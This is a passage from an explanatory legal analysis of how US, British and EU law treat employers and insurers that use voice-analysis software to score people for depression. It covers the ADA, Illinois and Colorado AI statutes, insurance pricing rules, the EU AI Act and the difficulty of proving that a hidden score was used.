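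A score that is not a medical examination can still violate the ADA, which bans selection criteria that screen out people with disabilities unless the criteria are job-related and necessary. If a confidence score tracked depression as closely as Kintsugi's score does, an employer using it would reject 71% of depressed applicants and 29% of the others. The employer might justify using it for telephone sales, but hardly for warehouse work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* gives a similar example, in which a county uses face and voice analysis and rejects qualified applicants who have autism or speech impairments.

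The Michigan Technology Law Review describes a split between the Seventh and Eighth Circuits over the MMPI, and supports the Seventh's position. In *Miller v. City of Springfield* (1998), the Eighth Circuit accepted psychological screening of police applicants as a business necessity. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Rent-A-Center, the employer in the Seventh Circuit case, never argued that it needed to test its managers. A police force would still have a better defence than a shop for screening applicants' voices.

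### Protection for people wrongly labelled as ill

The ADA offers two kinds of protection to people whom a depression screen wrongly flags.

The ban on medical examinations before an offer covers every applicant, healthy or not. In *Harrison v. Benchmark Electronics* (2010), a federal appeals court let an applicant sue over a medical question without first proving a disability. Applicants generally have to show that the question or test harmed them, for instance by leading the employer to reject them.

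The ADA also protects anyone whom an employer has "regarded as" disabled. Under amendments that took effect in 2009, an employer may not reject someone because it believes they have a physical or mental impairment, even if they don't have one. The employer need not believe the impairment is serious. The main exception is for conditions that are both minor and expected to last six months or less. The law would therefore cover a false label of depression or Parkinson's disease, but not of a cold.

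Protection against discrimination based on a perceived disability depends on the employer's reason for the decision. A recruiter who sees only an energy score of 42 out of 100 may truthfully say that they never thought the applicant was ill. The applicant could answer that the company chose software built to detect depression, so perceived illness was the reason for the rejection even if no one saw the label. That argument is reasonable but largely untested.

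Predictions of future illness are another gap in legal protection. In *Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway* (2019), the Seventh Circuit ruled that a railway had not regarded an obese applicant as disabled when it rejected him for fear that he would later develop conditions such as diabetes. An employer could use the same reasoning to reject someone whose voice suggested a risk of burnout next year. Rejecting someone over an early sign of Parkinson's should be different, because the disease has already begun.

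### Which federal guidance survives

In January 2025 the EEOC removed most of its material on AI in hiring from its website. The National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that the pages were still missing when checked in March 2026. The removed documents explained how existing law applied to hiring software but created no new duties, so employers have the same obligations as before.

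| Document | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| EEOC guidance on medical examinations (1995) | Online, and in effect until the agency withdraws it |
| EEOC guidance on the ADA and hiring software (2022) | Removed |
| EEOC page "Artificial Intelligence and the ADA" | Online in March 2026, but with broken links |
| EEOC fact sheet on wearable devices at work (2024) | Withdrawn |
| Justice Department guidance on AI in hiring | Online in July 2026; not binding |
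| EEOC enforcement plan for 2024–2028 | Online in March 2026, with AI among its priorities |

The 1995 guidance is the oldest document and the most useful for voice scores, because it contains the definition and the eight questions. The U.S. Department of Justice links to it when warning employers not to use hiring technology to seek medical information unlawfully. Neither document binds the courts, though the judges in *Karraker* relied heavily on the 1995 guidance.

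Enforcement has weakened more than the law has. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC has cut many of the statisticians and economists who help prove unintentional discrimination. The current chair's stated priorities do not include AI. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency has asked the White House to review a plan to scrap its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices that unintentionally discriminate. The guidelines cover race, sex, religion and national origin. Scrapping them would not remove the ADA's ban on criteria that screen out disabled people, because that ban is in the statute.

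### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Equality Act 2010 also separates health from hiring, but it regulates questions rather than tests. Section 60 bars employers from asking about an applicant's health before offering work, except for limited purposes such as checking whether the applicant can do an essential part of the job. Using software to analyse a recording may not count as "asking". A tribunal might read the word broadly, but the American ban on medical examinations fits covert voice analysis better.

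In Britain, only the equality regulator can act against an employer merely for asking an applicant about their health. If the employer asks and then rejects the applicant, the applicant can claim discrimination, and the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. British law also protects people an employer wrongly believes to be disabled. In *Chief Constable of Norfolk v Coffey* (2019), a police officer with mild hearing loss won her claim after a force refused her a transfer because it feared her hearing would get worse. Someone rejected over a predicted illness may therefore have a better claim in Britain than in Illinois.

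The EU's Employment Equality Directive (2000) bans disability discrimination in hiring and at work. The ban covers apparently neutral rules that disadvantage disabled people, unless the employer can justify them. The directive does not ban health questions before a job offer, so the limits on those come mainly from national law and the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an illness counts as a disability only if it causes a lasting limitation that hinders someone's working life, which depression may do but a chest infection usually does not. Germany's equality statute expressly protects workers and applicants whose employer only assumes that they are disabled.

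### Illinois and Colorado

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that "has the effect of" discriminating against protected groups. Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024) lists physical and mental disability among the protected characteristics. An applicant need not prove that the employer meant to discriminate, so an employer could break the law by accident if it rejected applicants using a confidence score and most of those rejected had depression. Employers must also disclose their use of AI to staff and applicants. The National Law Review puts the maximum penalty for repeat offenders at $70,000 per violation.

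An older Illinois statute addresses interviews more directly. Since 2020, an employer that uses AI to analyse recorded video interviews for jobs in the state must first explain to applicants how the AI works and what kinds of characteristics it assesses, and get their consent. Secretly scoring applicants for depression would break that rule. But the statute sets no penalty and does not cover phone interviews.

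Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to guard against discrimination by their software, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The next month the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which focuses on disclosure and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers scores that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and several other services. It exempts advertising and fraud prevention, and the fraud exemption could cover a voice-stress score used on an insurer's claims line.

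Suppose a Colorado employer rejects an applicant in February 2027 partly because of a depression score. Several duties would apply:

- Before using the software, the employer must give notice that it uses automated technology in hiring. A prominent public notice is enough.
- Within 30 days of the rejection, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language.
- If the applicant asks, it must name the software and its developer and list the types and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer has supplied those details.
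- It must offer a human review where that is "commercially reasonable".

The applicant might learn that the employer had analysed a voice recording with software from a company that sells depression screening. That would be enough to start asking questions, although the Act does not require the employer to disclose the score. Applicants can correct inaccurate data about themselves, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so a healthy applicant could not use the Act to make the employer change a false depression score.

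Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and must often give a company 60 days to fix a violation first, unless the company knowingly broke the rules. The attorney general's office has said it will initially focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind the office and gives businesses no basis for planning. Secret health scoring would be a strong candidate for enforcement as either an egregious or an intentional violation.

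California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they give people access to the software's output, which Colorado does not. But they apply only where software substantially replaces human judgement, so an employer whose recruiters properly review each score can avoid them. Colorado's Act has no such limit and applies to businesses of every size. Federal policy could still disrupt these state laws. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes a Trump administration executive order that challenges state regulation of AI.

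### What insurers may charge for

US health insurers generally may not base premiums on a person's health. Since 2014, the Affordable Care Act has required insurers that sell to individuals and small employers to accept all applicants during enrolment periods and to vary premiums only by age, location, family size and tobacco use. Large employers' health plans may not charge one worker more than a colleague because of illness. These insurers and plans therefore cannot lawfully raise a member's premium because of a depression score computed from that member's call.

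A health insurer can still profit from the score. Under Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run Medicare plans, the government pays more for members with certain diagnoses, including some forms of depression. A voice score is not a diagnosis, but the insurer could use it to choose which members to send to a doctor. The pricing ban also has gaps. In most states, insurers selling extra cover to people on Medicare may ask applicants who missed their initial enrolment period about their health and refuse them because of it.

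Life, disability-income and long-term-care insurers may generally refuse applicants or charge them more because of illness. People usually choose whether to buy these policies and know more about their own health than the insurer does. If everyone of the same age paid the same price, people who expected to claim would buy the most cover, and healthy people would find the price too high and drop out. Health insurance has the same problem, but Congress chose to cover ill people and spread the cost through subsidies and payments between insurers.

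The ADA does not prohibit ordinary underwriting unless an insurer uses it to evade the Act. State laws limit this freedom by banning "unfair discrimination", which broadly means charging different prices to people with the same risk. Insurers therefore have to justify higher prices with evidence about risk, and even a weak voice score might provide some.

Suppose that depression raises the yearly death rate by half and that a life insurer's screen performs as in the earlier workforce example, where about 21% of flagged people and 4% of cleared people had depression. The flagged group's death rate is then about 8% higher than the cleared group's. On these figures, the insurer could defend charging the flagged group 8% more, even though about four in five of its members do not have depression, but it could not defend charging them 50% more. However, a healthy person in the flagged group has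 the same risk as a healthy person in the cleared group, and could argue that any difference between their prices is unfair.

Since 2021, Colorado has barred insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate on grounds including disability. The statute's examples include credit scores, purchases and social media habits. Discrimination is unfair if a protected group does worse than the data's reasonable link to the insurer's losses and costs can explain. The 8% surcharge might pass that test, but the 50% surcharge should fail. An insurer could argue that a recording of its own phone call is not outside data, although the definition covers sources used to supplement traditional underwriting.

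Colorado's new automated-decisions Act adds little protection for insurance customers. It treats insurers covered by the 2021 law as already compliant in their insurance business, though not when they hire staff. The legislature did give the state's insurance commissioner power to write new rules on what insurers must tell consumers.

### Europe's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act treats software as high-risk if it evaluates job applicants, monitors workers, or assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Software that an insurer used to score depression and price life cover would be high-risk whether or not depression counts as an emotion. The Act does not name disability-income or long-term-care insurance, so whether they count as health insurance may depend on the policy.

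Developers of high-risk systems must manage the quality of their training data, document how the system works, measure its accuracy and design it for human oversight. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Life and health insurers must assess how such a system affects people's fundamental rights. Companies must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation.

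These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to launch early. Until then, European applicants and insurance customers must rely mainly on the GDPR, equality law and the parts of the AI Act already in force.

### Proving that a score existed

Before the ADA was passed in 1990, employers used to ask about health on application forms, so a rejected applicant could not tell whether the cause was an illness or a poor reference. The EEOC explains that Congress separated the stages of hiring to isolate medical information from everything else. If an employer withdraws an offer straight after a medical examination, the applicant can probably tell why. A secret voice score used before the offer again leaves a rejected applicant unable to tell whether health was the reason.

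Time limits make this worse. An American worker usually has 180 or 300 days to complain to the EEOC, depending on the state. Steven Karraker lost his claim over a missed promotion partly because he complained more than two years after the company filled the post. Courts sometimes extend the limit when an employer has hidden the facts, but an applicant has to find out before asking for an extension. Employers may also delete records in the meantime. Federal rules generally require private employers to keep hiring records for one year, compared with three years under Colorado's new Act and four under California's rules on automated hiring.

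Agencies that wait for complaints will probably receive few. New York City has required audits of hiring software for race and sex bias since July 2023, and its regulator received two complaints in two years. State auditors then checked 32 employers' websites and found at least 17 possible violations that the city had missed, according to the National Law Review.

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, shows another way to find evidence. Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. His repeated rejections formed a pattern that no single employer's decision would have shown. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. If courts hold vendors responsible, people could challenge a voice score used by many employers without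 first proving which of them relied on it. Suing a vendor would not help against an employer that downloaded a model and ran it alone.

European law eases the burden of proof, but only once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. The employer must then prove that there was none. In *Meister* (2012), a German company twice rejected a woman without an interview, and she asked whether it had hired someone else. The EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to know, but that a refusal to give any information could count as evidence against the employer. An applicant may learn more through a GDPR access request.

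Researchers could also test employers without waiting for a victim, by submitting interviews from equally qualified volunteers, 100 with depression and 100 without. If the employer decided solely by a model as accurate as Kintsugi's, it would reject about 71 of the volunteers with depression and 29 of those without. Human recruiters may also be biased against people who sound depressed, so this gap would not by itself prove that software was the cause, but it would give a regulator good reason to inspect the system.

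### Three cases in three places

The table assumes a company knowingly records someone and secretly scores the recording for depression on its own computers. Illinois, Washington and Germany restrict secret recording, but a standard notice that a call is being recorded usually satisfies the law in the two US states, so the table focuses on the scoring.

The job applicant has the strongest protection in all three places. The life-insurance caller has little protection in either US state, although Illinois requires insurers to explain a refusal or tell the customer how to ask for the reasons, which could reveal a score. The smart-speaker owner's outcome depends most on location.

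| Case | Place | Biometric and AI law | Health-privacy law | Discrimination and insurance law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant in a video interview | Illinois | Written release needed if the software makes a voiceprint | HIPAA does not apply | No medical test before an offer; consent needed for AI analysis of the video |
| Job applicant in a video interview | Washington | State biometric law does not fit health scores | Unclear whether the My Health My Data Act covers applicants | Same federal ban; state law also protects people wrongly thought disabled |
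| Job applicant in a video interview | Germany | Emotion-recognition ban applies, on the Commission's reading | Unlawful under the GDPR | Discrimination banned even if the employer only assumes a disability |
| Life-insurance caller | Illinois | Insurer probably exempt | HIPAA does not apply; customer can ask for reasons | Insurer may charge for health risks it can justify |
| Life-insurance caller | Washington | Insurer probably exempt | Insurer largely exempt | Insurer may charge more if statistics show a real difference in risk |
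| Life-insurance caller | Germany | Insurer must disclose the software | Explicit consent needed | Insurer may charge more using recognised actuarial methods |
| Smart-speaker owner | Illinois | Written release needed if the software makes a voiceprint | HIPAA does not apply | Little protection unless the score affects a job, loan or insurance |
| Smart-speaker owner | Washington | State biometric law does not fit health scores | Consent needed for the score; owner can sue over financial harm | Little protection unless the score affects a job, loan or insurance |
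| Smart-speaker owner | Germany | Company must disclose the software | Explicit consent needed | Little protection unless the score affects a job, loan or insurance |
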